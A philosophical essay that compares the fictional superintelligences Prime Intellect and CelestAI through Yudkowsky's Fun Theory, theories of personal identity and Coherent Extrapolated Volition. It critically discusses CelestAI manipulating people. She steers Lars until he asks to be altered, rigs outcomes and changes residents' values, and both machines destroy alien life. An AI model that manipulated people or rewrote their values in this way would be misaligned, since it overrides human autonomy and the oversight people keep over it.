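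Chalmers gives the best arguments for and against surviving an upload in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain with equivalent circuits every month. He would surely survive the first month, and no later month seems more dangerous, so after a hundred months he should still be there. It would be odd if making the same replacements in an afternoon killed him. But if a machine scanned him harmlessly and started up a copy, as in the dialogue about B, the copy would seem to be someone else, and killing him afterwards wouldn't turn the copy into him. Chalmers is more confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, which CelestAI doesn't offer.

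In Williams's novel, Caroline did not exist after the rabies experiment until Prime Intellect rebuilt her. Everyone, including Caroline, treats the rebuilt woman as the same person. A reader who agrees but thinks that uploading killed David has to explain how the two cases differ.

So if seven billion people upload, two readers who both want people to live and be happy may disagree about whether those people were saved or killed. Parfit's view makes it harder to call this a disagreement about facts. He thought that once we know exactly how the later mind is related to the earlier one, there is no further fact about whether it is the same person. If so, no discovery could show that either reader was wrong. They would be disagreeing about what makes survival worth having, which is at least partly a matter of values.

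Uncertainty about surviving the upload also helps CelestAI persuade people. Suppose a refuser expects to live forty more years on Earth. She thinks she has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving the upload, but expects ten thousand years in Equestria if she does. On average, uploading gives her a hundred years. Few people would accept a 99 per cent chance of death for that, but a similar argument might persuade someone with weaker doubts.

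### People created by accident

CelestAI might also create and kill people without intending to. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that a machine trying to predict a human very accurately has a reason to build a very detailed model of that human. If the model is detailed enough, it may have thoughts and feelings, and so be a person. The machine could run a huge number of such models and delete each one once it had its answer.

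Some predictions don't carry this risk. When Caroline asks about Timothy, Prime Intellect suggests that he may lose interest in death sports once he has exhausted his rebellious streak. This could be based on a rule of thumb about rebellious young men, which is clearly not a person. Manoeuvring Lars into making a particular request at a particular moment probably requires a much more detailed model. If CelestAI tried a thousand approaches on detailed models of each of the seven billion people she was trying to make happy, she would create seven trillion short-lived persons.

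Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that the machine applies to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person but may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so 0 guarantees that the model is not a person, while 1 means only that it might be.

Designers can write such a test without a complete theory of consciousness, since it can leave the difficult cases unresolved. But a test that always gave 1 would be useless, because the machine could never model anything. Designers need a test that clears enough simple models for the machine to do its work and never clears a person.

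If all seven trillion models were persons and the test wrongly cleared one in a million, it would let through seven million. The real figure could be higher. The machine is searching for accurate models, and a person is an extremely accurate model of a person, so the search would tend to find the persons the test had missed.

Lawrence's ban on interpreting human minds accidentally gives Cyberspace some protection from this. Because of the ban, Prime Intellect often misjudges what people need, but it is also less likely to fill its memory with copies of them.

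### Making someone who enjoys the role

CelestAI creates Butterscotch on purpose, and Butterscotch likes her life with Light Sparks. Some readers, including the Eldraeverse author, still think CelestAI wrongs ponies by creating them as a means to satisfy someone else.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making people of this kind. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), he imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can build an artificial person to almost any specification, including one who loves doing laundry. His defence goes roughly like this:

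1. Slavery is wrong largely because it forces people to live against their own desires and interests, but this person wants to do the laundry and finds it fulfilling.
2. Her desires come from a designer, while ours come from evolution and upbringing. We didn't choose ours either, so hers are no less her own.
3. Building her with other desires would have produced someone else. She has lost nothing, because her only alternative was not to exist.

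Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to delight in diving into the sun and dying there to take some measurements. Sun Probe wants to go and would not otherwise exist, so Petersen's three steps seem to apply. Yet something has gone badly wrong if a being with the moral standing of a human throws its life away for a minor scientific result. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that designers should give such beings a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to explore values other than those they started with.

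Their earlier paper answers Petersen's third step with an example. Someone builds a robot with a human-grade mind that costs ten dollars a month to maintain, then decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, the owner replies that it should be grateful to have lived at all. This reply obviously fails, just as parents can't justify killing a child by saying they would never have had one on any other terms.

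Petersen could accept this and still defend designing people to do laundry, since people can love a humble job without thinking their lives are worth less than clean shirts. The case against creating Butterscotch therefore depends on how she regards herself and what she is free to do. She seems to pass the test of self-respect, since she is Light Sparks's partner and doesn't have to think herself inferior to him.

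Her freedom is more doubtful, because CelestAI can choose a pony's desires precisely enough that she will never want to leave. Timothy's parents also had hopes for the person they made, but he left them and took up something they must have hated.

Suppose Light Sparks grows tired of Butterscotch. If Hanna's definition of "human" covers ponies, CelestAI still has to satisfy Butterscotch's values. If the definition excludes them, Butterscotch's happiness matters only as long as some human cares about it. She then has the same standing as the aliens, although she is much luckier.

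Cyberspace also has a created servant, Prime Intellect. Williams has Lawrence say that it considers itself sentient and compare the Three Laws to its sex drive. It obsesses over them but can never be sure it understands them. The Third Law also ranks its existence below human orders, which is almost exactly what Schwitzgebel and Garza tell designers to avoid. Prime Intellect may not even be a contented servant, since it broods about Caroline for centuries.

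Caroline always insists that Prime Intellect is just a computer, but when she tells the story to Nugget, she says that she and Lawrence "killed it". If Prime Intellect was a person, Lawrence wronged it before it had harmed anyone. In *Can't Unbirth a Child* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against building a superintelligence that is itself a person, because its makers would have obligations to it and could not undo having created it.

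### What can no longer exist

Prime Intellect and CelestAI also prevent future life. The four hundred worlds would have had more generations, and some of the lifeless planets that CelestAI converts might have produced life in another billion years.

Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs anyone. On one view, an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist have no complaint. Only the aliens alive when the machine arrived would then have one. Others think a world is worse if it contains fewer good lives, whoever would have lived them.

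The second view supports this charge, but it also gives CelestAI a defence. Suppose she takes apart a planet of ten billion aliens and uses the material to run ten trillion happy ponies. Anyone who only counts good lives must say she has made the world much better. Readers who are appalled must think that killing is wrong even when it makes room for more happiness, or that the aliens' way of life had a value that ponies can't replace.

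One reader in a discussion of such futures suggested that if humans controlled the whole reachable universe, they could choose the best mixture of human descendants, minds designed by people and aliens that had evolved independently. CelestAI controls a great deal of space, and her mixture contains no aliens outside Hanna's definition. The seven-grade scale in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* excludes any space behind the "well-defended borders" of advanced aliens. That may be realistic about how far a civilisation could spread, but it doesn't settle what that civilisation owes to aliens who can't defend themselves.

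### Charges against any granted-wish future

The objection about existing aliens applies only to the two machines' definitions. A machine that gave weight to every thinking creature could grant wishes without destroying anyone's planet, though it would have to turn down more requests because more would conflict. A better definition might not have been enough to fix Prime Intellect. Williams says its underlying fault is that it has no ethical system, only goals framed in terms of immediate human desires.

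Destructive uploading is also avoidable, since a machine that can cure every disease could leave people in their bodies. People who refuse the machine's offer are harder to protect. If it offers something much better than ordinary life, most people will accept, and those who stay behind will lose neighbours and colleagues. The machine can keep their hospital open, but it can't restore their town as it was without forcing others to stay.

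A machine can avoid making lovers to order, but any machine that satisfies people's values has to understand them, and the more detail it needs, the greater the risk that it will create persons by accident. A machine that acts only on stated wishes runs less of this risk, but it may fail people as Prime Intellect failed Caroline.

Any use of the universe rules out other uses, so every possible future excludes some people and some kinds of value. Neither machine lets its residents change which ones it excludes. A machine that left some planets alone and let its residents revise its instructions would still exclude a great deal, but they could stop it when somebody noticed a mistake.

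## Yudkowsky's Fun Theory and how the two worlds fare under it

A machine that did no harm to outsiders could still build a world that was dull or miserable to live in. Yudkowsky wrote Fun Theory, a series of essays, between December 2008 and January 2009 to try to work out what would make such a world good. The series includes *Complex Novelty*, *Interpersonal Entanglement* and *In Praise of Boredom*.

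LessWrong's page on *Fun Theory* quotes Yudkowsky's reasons for writing the series. George Orwell and other critics had complained that authors never manage to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Orwell thought the Christian Heaven, as people usually portray it, would attract nobody. Opponents of life extension often cite this failure to argue that people would only be bored. Yudkowsky worried that people wouldn't work for a better future if nobody could picture one worth living in.

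He also wanted to answer believers who say that God allows suffering because people need freedom, responsibility and self-reliance. If one can describe a world that offers more of these than ours does, then ours wasn't designed to provide them. And he hoped to show that people value many things, because discussions of the future tend to pick one, such as pleasure, and imagine a world with as much of it as possible.

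### What happens when one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has reliably inherited human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the third is possible.

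Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several values would be fatal, but not that losing just any value would be. This fits the suggestion in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of William MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), that the worth of a future is a product of separate factors.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a future without human values to be wonderful, even in some alien way. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, but he thinks the wish for a strange and wonderful universe is itself a human value. A machine that lacked this value, such as one that valued only making paperclips, would have no reason to create such a universe.

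Hanna avoided most of this danger by referring to people's values without listing them. Lawrence didn't do this, but Cyberspace still contains friendship and music because people there have human values and can ask for what they want. The exceptions are the wireheads, who live much like Yudkowsky's first mind.

### Challenge and strength

*High Challenge* (2008) begins with the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But games take effort too, so people will want programs to get them past the difficult parts. This raises the question of why one programmer should make a game harder while another makes it easier. The easiest game would just display "YOU WIN" forever.

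Yudkowsky concludes that people should aim to replace bad work with better work. He distinguishes goals that are good to reach from goals that are good to pursue. If someone has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers one for thirty dollars, they should buy it at once, because the patients matter more than the search. But once cancer is gone, curing it can't give anyone's life a direction, so people need activities worth doing for their own sake.

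By this standard, Prime Intellect was right to remove Caroline's tumours. Its mistake was to treat everything people do as if only the result mattered.

One of Yudkowsky's readers saw no difference between valuing an activity and valuing a final state that includes memories of it. But if a machine can create false memories, someone who only remembers running a race may be in the same final state as someone who ran it, and Yudkowsky wants the race to have happened. Another reader, who had spent just over a thousand hours playing the online game *World of Warcraft*, thought much of its appeal lay in clear goals and a steady trickle of rewards, which he compared to wireheading. CelestAI's bits could have the same appeal.

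*Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) points out that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while we depend on tools we couldn't make and don't understand. We need specialists now, but a richer civilisation could let people do more for themselves. Yudkowsky also thinks discovering something is much more fun than reading about it. He says people in a good world should become more formidable over time.

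### Shortcuts and temptations

An extra option can make life worse even for people who refuse it. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Harmful Options* (2008), and it became law 17 in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so those who choose between very different options tend to dwell on what they gave up. Having a way around a challenge also makes it feel less real. This would explain why Caroline can't solve her problem by turning down the machine's help.

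A commenter on the laws doubted that shortcuts always do this damage. People who compete to finish video games as fast as possible still feel that the contest is real, even though software tools can produce faster runs. The commenter thought this was because it is natural to require a human player with a real controller. Shortcuts may matter less when everybody shares a rule against them, as the death jockeys do.

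Law 18 concerns options so tempting that one weak moment could ruin a very long life. Yudkowsky's example is the Golden Oecumene, the setting of novels by John C. Wright, where people can disappear into perfect virtual worlds. A commenter signing as JCW replied that people there could buy stronger willpower or sign a "werewolf contract", which lets somebody else overrule them in circumstances they have specified. Yudkowsky answered that some characters refuse the contract out of pride, and that it might be better not to introduce such temptations at all.

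Wireheading is this kind of temptation. Since Prime Intellect will agree to ignore cries for help during a Death Contract, it might also agree to ignore requests for wireheading. But it put a time limit on every Death Contract after AnneMarie's collapse, so it would probably limit this agreement too, and people would have to keep renewing their protection forever.

### Gods and rules

*Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is about the Culture, the setting of several novels by Iain M. Banks. Banks describes it in *A few notes on The Culture* as a civilisation formed from seven or eight humanoid species about nine thousand years ago. The Culture has no use for money because it can make almost anything its citizens want. Machines called Minds, which are vastly more intelligent than humans, run its ships and habitats.

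Yudkowsky objects that the humans in such a world are no longer the main characters in their own lives. The two remedies he sees are to change people's emotions so that they don't mind being unnecessary, or to keep the superior minds well away from what people are trying to do. He thinks people could probably build a powerful AI that isn't conscious and doesn't meddle.

*Free to Optimize* (2009) is about how such a machine could help people without running their lives. Yudkowsky starts with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. This makes the law predictable, so people can plan around it, though the principle once seemed to him as absurd as making engineers copy the choices of past engineers. A machine that kept stepping in, even to help, would make planning difficult. He therefore suggests that it choose good rules at the start, make them the same for everyone,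 and let people work out their own lives within them.

### Consequences, emotions and pain

A life also needs events with lasting effects. In *Emotional Involvement* (2009), Yudkowsky says no video game has affected him as strongly as helping one real person. Under Law 12, one brilliant game after another doesn't add up to a life story.

*Changing Emotions* (2009) argues that altering minds is much more dangerous than altering bodies or surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines waking up with a woman's brain as well as a woman's body. He thinks the body would be the easy part, but doubts he would call the person with the new brain "me". Under Law 23, designers should therefore first see what they can achieve by changing the environment, and then prefer small mental changes to large ones. One commenter found this strange, since many people who look forward to such technology want it precisely to improve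 their minds.

In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky points out that a novice can cause intense pain in seconds, while even an expert needs hours to produce equally intense pleasure. He considers two ways to correct this. One, which the philosopher David Pearce favors, is to abolish suffering entirely. The other is to keep some pain but make people stronger, so that there are "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". Yudkowsky prefers the second, though he admits he may only be afraid of a larger change. Equestria, which still has minor pains and some mental suffering, is close to his preference. In Cyberspace, people can have as much pain as they want, and AnneMarie ends up broken.

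In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky says that Benjamin Franklin would agree that life has improved since the eighteenth century but would still find some of the improvements disgusting and frightening. He thinks we should expect to react to a better future in the same way. He once invented a world by adding every idea he could think of that was arguably good but offended him. It had no textbooks, and talking about science in public was as rude as revealing the end of a film. To his surprise, he began to like it. *Building Weirdtopia* (2009) turns this into an exercise in which readers imagine a world that is arguably better than ours but, unlike most utopias and dystopias, doesn't confirm their existing opinions.

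Equestria arguably passes this test, since most people would feel out of place as ponies. But Yudkowsky warns that being shocking doesn't make an idea right, because most possible changes would make things worse. Hanna chose ponies because she was making a game for Hasbro, and nobody had argued that they would improve human life.

### Scoring the two worlds

The table applies ten of the laws to the worlds as Williams and Iceman describe them. Yudkowsky did not assign the marks, since the examples in his list come from other fiction, including work by Banks and Wright.

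| Law | Prime Intellect's Cyberspace | CelestAI's Equestria |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Life should offer good challenges | Partly: the machine sets no challenges, but people such as Timothy and Lawrence build their own | Yes: Light Sparks has to learn magic from scratch |
| 8. Life should keep getting better | No: people could have almost anything from the first day, and six hundred years haven't made Caroline happier | Yes: CelestAI keeps looking for ways to satisfy each resident more, though some involve changing the resident |
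| 11. People should grow stronger | No: people get most things by asking, and the wireheads do nothing for themselves | Partly: residents gain skills but depend on CelestAI for everything |
| 12. Events should have lasting consequences | Partly: the machine undoes every death, but it can't repair AnneMarie or a broken friendship | Yes: Light Sparks and Butterscotch share one continuing life |
| 13. People should make their own destinies | Yes: the machine generally waits for requests and applies the same laws to everyone | No: CelestAI leads Lars through a miserable month until he asks her to alter him |
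| 14. Superior minds should keep out of the way | No: the machine can do at once almost anything that people might attempt | Partly: residents live among ponies they can compete with, but CelestAI arranges the competition |
| 17. Options shouldn't spoil challenges | No: outside a Death Contract, anyone can skip a difficulty by asking | Partly: CelestAI withholds some shortcuts but offers residents changes to their minds |
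| 18. People shouldn't face ruinous temptations | No: anyone can become a wirehead, and nobody comes back | Partly: residents' pleasures have to involve friendship and ponies, but people on Earth face repeated offers they can't reverse |
| 21. People should need other people | Partly: their companions are human, but nobody depends on them for anything practical | No: CelestAI makes friends and lovers to suit each resident |
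| 23. Designers should avoid tampering with minds | Yes: Lawrence forbids it without permission, though the wireheads find a way around him | No: everyone who uploads comes to find ponies attractive |

If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half, Cyberspace scores 3.5 out of 10 and Equestria scores 5. The difference is too small to mean much. Williams shows little of ordinary life in Cyberspace, and a reader who thinks Butterscotch is as complicated and independent as any human would mark Equestria higher on law 21. Adding the marks also assumes that success on one law can make up for failure on another, which is doubtful if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks.

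Cyberspace clearly passes only two of the ten laws, and Equestria fails both. Lawrence's ban on reading and altering minds keeps Prime Intellect from managing people's lives, but it also prevents the machine from working out what sort of challenge would suit them. CelestAI knows Light Sparks well enough to give him the right amount of difficulty, and also well enough to steer him. To pass all ten laws, a machine would need to understand people as well as she does but interfere much less.

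The empty Earth where Caroline spends her last seventy-three years does well on laws 10 to 14. She and Lawrence make what they need, their actions have consequences, and no superior mind is present, unless Prime Intellect secretly made the place. But under law 24, a good world has no pointless, unendurable pain, and Caroline can't treat her youngest son's painful condition. Fun Theory therefore doesn't support her decision to discard everything, since she could have kept medicine and still had plenty to do.

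### Why a machine that satisfies values might break the laws

CelestAI's low marks are puzzling. If the laws describe what people value, a machine that satisfies values ought to obey them without being told. The argument goes like this:

1. The laws describe what human beings value in a life.
2. CelestAI gives her residents what they value.
3. So the lives she gives them obey the laws.

Since she breaks at least three of the ten laws in the table, one of the first two steps must be wrong.

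Step 2 is the most obvious one to doubt, because Hanna restricted CelestAI to friendship and ponies. Someone who values solitude, or having a human body, can't have that in Equestria. A defender can reply that most people lose very little, because they can still love, learn and compete as ponies.

But the restriction also gives CelestAI a reason to break law 23. Lars is miserable partly because he doesn't enjoy being a pony. A machine that could give him a human body and human company could have made him happier without altering his mind. CelestAI can't offer him those, so she has to alter him. Without the pony requirement she would have had less need to alter people, though she might still have done so where it was the easiest way to satisfy them.

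A second objection is that CelestAI may provide only the feeling of running one's own life. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky says that it matters to a runner whether an outside intelligence chose them to win. Suppose Light Sparks enters ten magic contests with a 30 per cent chance of winning each, so he would normally win about three. CelestAI can predict how everybody will perform on any given day, and she holds each contest on a day when he will come first. He casts every spell himself and his rivals try their hardest, but he wins all ten because she chose him to win.

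CelestAI's defender can reasonably reply that if Light Sparks cares about winning fairly, rigging the calendar leaves that value unfulfilled, even if he never finds out. A machine that satisfied his values would therefore leave the calendar alone. This reply works only if Hanna's instruction means fulfilling his values and not just making him feel satisfied.

Even a scrupulous CelestAI would find it hard not to interfere with him, since she knows who would win a contest on any date she picks. *Free to Optimize* suggests a way out. She could set one calendar for every contest in Equestria without considering who would benefit. She would still know the results in advance, but she wouldn't have chosen them for his sake.

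The defender has more trouble with the possibility that CelestAI will change what Light Sparks values. If she persuades him to stop caring about fairness, she can rig the contests without frustrating him. According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page, the theory aims to serve the values people already have, not to invent new ones. It does allow people to give up values they would rather not have, such as bloodlust. Residents who agree to CelestAI's changes may seem to be doing that, but Lars didn't reach his decision by free reflection.

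The third objection is that a world could obey all 31 laws even if the machine running it killed aliens and took their planets apart for raw material. According to Law 30, people in a better world might care about "outside minds", but CelestAI's residents know little or nothing of what she does to such minds.

Yudkowsky can reply that the laws are about how good life is for the inhabitants, and that he ends the list by saying there may be other laws. Given his wider views, he would certainly condemn both machines. In *Value is Fragile*, he remembers reading science fiction as a child in which the villains enslaved aliens for not looking human. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy among the three human qualities whose loss would do the most harm to the future.

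Even if CelestAI gave her residents exactly what they value, she might not save the aliens, because she would care about the aliens only as much as her residents did. Most people care a little about strangers on distant planets and a great deal about their own families, so a machine that weighed those concerns accurately might still take the aliens' planets. This objection would remain even if CelestAI had no pony theme and respected everyone's autonomy.

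### Readers whom the laws don't suit

Step 1 is doubtful too. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, the LessWrong contributor Alicorn (2012) went through the laws and found that many of them didn't describe what she wanted. Her whole response to law 9, which says people shouldn't know exactly what improvements are coming, was a scream in capital letters.

She also disliked law 17. If an AI could get her out of a difficulty but held back to give her a challenge, she would resent it as she had resented busywork at school. On law 10, she pointed out that people can do things for each other as well as for themselves. She might want to play the flute now and leave learning to whittle one until "century seventeen".

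A friend told Alicorn that the biggest problem in many people's lives was knowing they weren't good at much, so living by one's own strength had some appeal. Alicorn didn't mind if others chose to live that way, but she objected to a world that required it. She didn't want to eat insects for fifty years while she learned to fire pots to cook in. Another commenter thought it fairer to imagine living on today's food while learning to make something far better. That sounds much less grim, though people who had already tasted the better food might disagree.

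One commenter joked that Alicorn would have to complete a singing quest to get a flute. When somebody objected that good flute players may be bad singers, the commenter suggested that the world's rules could suit each person without that person choosing them. Someone who only wanted to play the flute would receive one at the start and earn other rewards by playing it. CelestAI already adapts Equestria to each resident in much this way. Tailored rules conflict with Yudkowsky's suggestion of stable rules that are the same for everyone, but they would suit Alicorn better.

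Alicorn objected more broadly that no list of laws would satisfy everyone forever. If a machine enforced such a list, people who couldn't have what they wanted would know that somebody had decided to keep it from them. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, replied that the laws teach readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias and were never meant as a program for an AI. The AI would need a method for finding out what the rules should be.

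Nesov's reply seems right about the purpose of the laws, and it makes CelestAI look better, because she has a method for finding out what each person wants and would be unlikely to make Alicorn whittle. Someone like Alicorn could be better off in Equestria than in a world that followed all 31 laws, provided she didn't mind being a pony.

Commenters also argued about Law 12. One accused Yudkowsky of assuming that nothing carries over from one virtual adventure to the next, when people can learn from them, talk about them and share them with friends, and designing one is challenging work. Alicorn accepted the law as long as it didn't rule out really good video games and fiction.

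*Fun Theory in EverQuest* (2018) applies the laws to a real online game, whose world continues while players are away. Its author had spent a large part of his youth in the game and thought it met several of the laws well. Players formed groups of no more than six, in which everybody had a job, and a single death could undo hours of work. He remembered hunting across open plains, though he had been sitting in a windowless room. He regretted choosing a character who could manage alone, because he had enjoyed the groups most. He also thought that removing tedious tasks such as long journeys had made the game worse, because those tasks gave people reasons to deal with each other.

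These are one man's fond memories, but they suggest that lasting relationships matter more for law 12 than whether a world is virtual. Equestria has such relationships, and so do the death jockeys, who know and compete with each other for centuries. Their adventures therefore aren't disconnected episodes, even though every injury disappears.

### Whether advice for authors can serve as a theory of welfare

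Yudkowsky addressed the laws to "the would-be author or futurist", but a world can be good to read about without being good to live in. One reader loved the television series *House* but would have hated to be any of its characters. A commenter on Alicorn's post said that the best international conflict for a novel is a world war, while the best one in reality is months of negotiation over a boring legal document. He added that people in any real utopia would want to spend hundreds of hours watching videos of kittens, but no literary utopia shows them doing so.

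*Serious Stories* says that improving a story is different from improving a life, and several of Yudkowsky's laws reflect this. Law 14 allows a real civilisation to change people so that they don't mind being overshadowed by machines, but says that fiction for human readers can't do this. Law 24 leaves open whether abolishing pain would be good, but rules it out for stories. So CelestAI's habit of changing her residents until they are content may break the rules for fiction more clearly than the rules for a good life.

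But he also thinks stories can reveal problems. When he was younger, he pictured a future in which AI was a safe genie that would grant each person's wishes. He couldn't think of any stories to set there, because people would wish their problems away, and he assumed this was only a difficulty for writers. He later decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, and that he should have treated the missing stories as a warning.

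That genie is much like Prime Intellect. Williams did write a story about it, but he had to use people who asked it for trouble and a woman who wanted it gone. Iceman's task was easier because CelestAI gives her residents problems they can't wish away. If the younger Yudkowsky had judged the two worlds by their stories, he would probably have preferred Equestria.

Yudkowsky ends his laws by leaving readers to work out how to satisfy all of them at once. Writers have since tried to imagine such worlds. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page lists several stories, including Stuart Armstrong's *The Adventure* (2020) and Tomás B.'s *The Maker of MIND* (2021). A successful story would answer Orwell by showing a future that readers wanted to enter. Since a reader can finish the story in an evening, it would be weaker evidence about how people would feel after living there for a thousand years.

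## What the disagreement shows about how far human values diverge

Alicorn and Yudkowsky wanted different lives from the same all-powerful machine, and readers who argue about Equestria and Cyberspace seem to as well. But two people with identical values can disagree about a world because they believe different things about it or compare it with different alternatives, so these disagreements don't by themselves show that humans want incompatible things. A disagreement is evidence of different values only if it would remain after both people had settled those matters.

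### Sorting the sources of the split

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would happen if readers shared all the relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | One reader compares Equestria with today's world, another with the best possible one | It would disappear once both said which comparison they were making |
| Readings of the plot | Whether the empty Earth is real or Prime Intellect made it | It would disappear if readers agreed to suppose one answer |
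| Predictions | Whether everyone in Cyberspace would end up wireheading | It would disappear, but nobody has the evidence |
| Beliefs about minds | Whether David survives as Light Sparks, and whether the ponies are conscious | Some of it would disappear, though what counts as survival may be partly a matter of values |
| Theories of well-being | Whether Lars is well off after CelestAI alters him | Most of it would remain |
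| Tastes | Whether one would mind being a pony | It would remain, but nobody would have to give way |
| Concern for outsiders | How much the aliens' deaths count against the residents' happiness | It would remain among readers who had thought about the aliens |

Readers who disagree about the plot can still compare their values by judging Caroline's actions under each interpretation. One reader might say that what she did was monstrous if the empty Earth is real, but forgivable if the machine made it. Another reader who gives the same two verdicts agrees with the first about values, even if the two disagree about which ending Williams wrote.

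Theories of well-being are harder to classify. People change their minds about them after hearing arguments, as they do about facts. But two readers could know everything about Lars's brain and still disagree about whether his life is good for him. One of them may be making a philosophical mistake, but until somebody finds it, they would ask a machine for different things.

Readers may differ less in their concern for outsiders than they seem to, because CelestAI harvests the alien planets near the end of the story and some readers probably forget about them. A reader who calls Equestria a utopia but takes it back when reminded of the aliens hasn't changed values. One who remembers the aliens and still calls it a utopia either gives them little weight or thinks the residents' happiness makes up for the aliens' deaths.

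To see how much this sorting could matter, suppose that 100 readers split evenly over whether Equestria is a horror. Of the 50 who say it is, 20 would still choose it over today's world, another 12 reject it only because they think uploading is fatal, and another 6 reject it only because they think the ponies feel nothing. If all 38 would change their minds once those points were settled, the split would go from 50–50 to 88–12 in Equestria's favor.

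But shared information can also divide people who used to agree. A hedonist and someone who values contact with reality may both refuse to upload because they think it would kill them. If they learn that it wouldn't, the hedonist will happily upload, but the other may still refuse. The count of 12 remaining objectors could therefore be too low as well as too high.

### Why human values might converge

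The most obvious reason to expect human values to be similar is that human brains are similar. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that evolution could hardly have made them otherwise. A complicated organ or instinct needs many genes working together. If it needed six, and one person in ten had each gene, only one person in a million would have all six (0.1⁶), which is too rare for natural selection to favour much. But if 99 per cent of people had each gene, about 94 per cent would have the whole set.

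A gene that helps only in combination with others can't spread far until the others are nearly universal, so by the time a species has a complex adaptation, practically every member has some version of it. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, such as telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous. He allows one exception to this uniformity, for differences between the sexes where evolution has pulled them in opposite directions.

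If he is right, everyone who reads these stories has much the same capacity for boredom, love and sympathy, though the details can differ from person to person. One commenter pointed out that people who are nearly identical compared with all possible minds can still seem enormously varied to each other, and that what everybody shares can't settle an argument between them. The commenter also guessed that the essay was preparing for a claim about a common human morality. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that it wasn't.

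Other critics questioned the biology. Evolution can maintain several personality types at once if each does better when it is rare. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a LessWrong post from 2010, reports Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's argument that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects, even if there has been no time for complex new ones to evolve. Minor adaptations seem like they could change how soon someone gets bored of carving table legs.

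A more ambitious hope is that people would agree if they understood more. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should work out what every living person would want if they understood more, including how they would influence one another as they matured, and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky mentions the future in Williams's novel as a trap to avoid, though he thought careless programmers would be much more likely to kill everyone than to create such a future.

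To show how reflection could remove a conflict, he describes a man called Fred who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The machine looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him. So Fred now wants the opposite of what Steve's friends want, but he would agree with them if he were more like the man he wishes to be.

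The machine would consider more than the number of people who held a preference, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would leave the choice open where people's wishes diverged, and shut down if their wishes were too chaotic to predict.

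These precautions show that Yudkowsky did not take agreement for granted. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers clever and cautious enough to build the same machine, who expect that people everywhere would accept Islam if they were wiser. He suspects that everyone would instead become an atheist. He and the programmers could agree to use his procedure because each side expects the result to match its own view, but that agreement would not show that their values converge.

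A defender of the idea predicted that a machine extrapolating his brain alone would reach the same final answers as one extrapolating everyone's. He thought he would want the machine to consult everyone else, and that the universe has far more resources than his selfish desires could use. This is plausible for someone who cares about other minds, but it gives little reason to expect the same of someone who doesn't.

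### Why reflection might drive people apart

The LessWrong post *CEV* (2014) argues that trying to make people wiser works against trying to make them agree. People's practical choices are more alike than their distant ideals, and being "more the people we wished we were" depends on those ideals. The post suggests finding out what humanity agrees on before extrapolating.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain kind of simulation could end with every cell switched off. The hunter-gatherer can't have the scientist's ambition until he has learned much more, so learning can give people new desires as well as better ways to satisfy old ones. What they learn depends on who teaches them, and a machine carrying out Coherent Extrapolated Volition would have to choose between possible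 teachers. In a discussion of the proposal, one commenter said that some people would send a friend to LessWrong to become wiser and others would send him to church.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions ten degrees apart will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about seventeen miles apart after a hundred miles. People may agree now only because humanity has done very little moral reflection.

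Much of that agreement is also about means. Nearly everybody wants health, because it helps with almost any other aim. Once a machine has made everyone healthy, a hedonist and a desire theorist would want it to do different things next. The hedonist's ideal life might eventually become unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which a desire theorist would consider a poor life.

The comparison with walking leaves out the possibility that people's values will converge. If there are moral truths, reflection might lead people to them from any starting point. MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely in that case, but they expect the truth would seem alien to most people. People might learn it without caring about it, or avoid learning it because they would then have to act on it. If there are no moral truths, there is no obvious reason for people's values to converge.

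Some people might not want to follow their wiser selves anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying their partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify favouring one person over everyone else. Most of us would still buy the present despite that suspicion.

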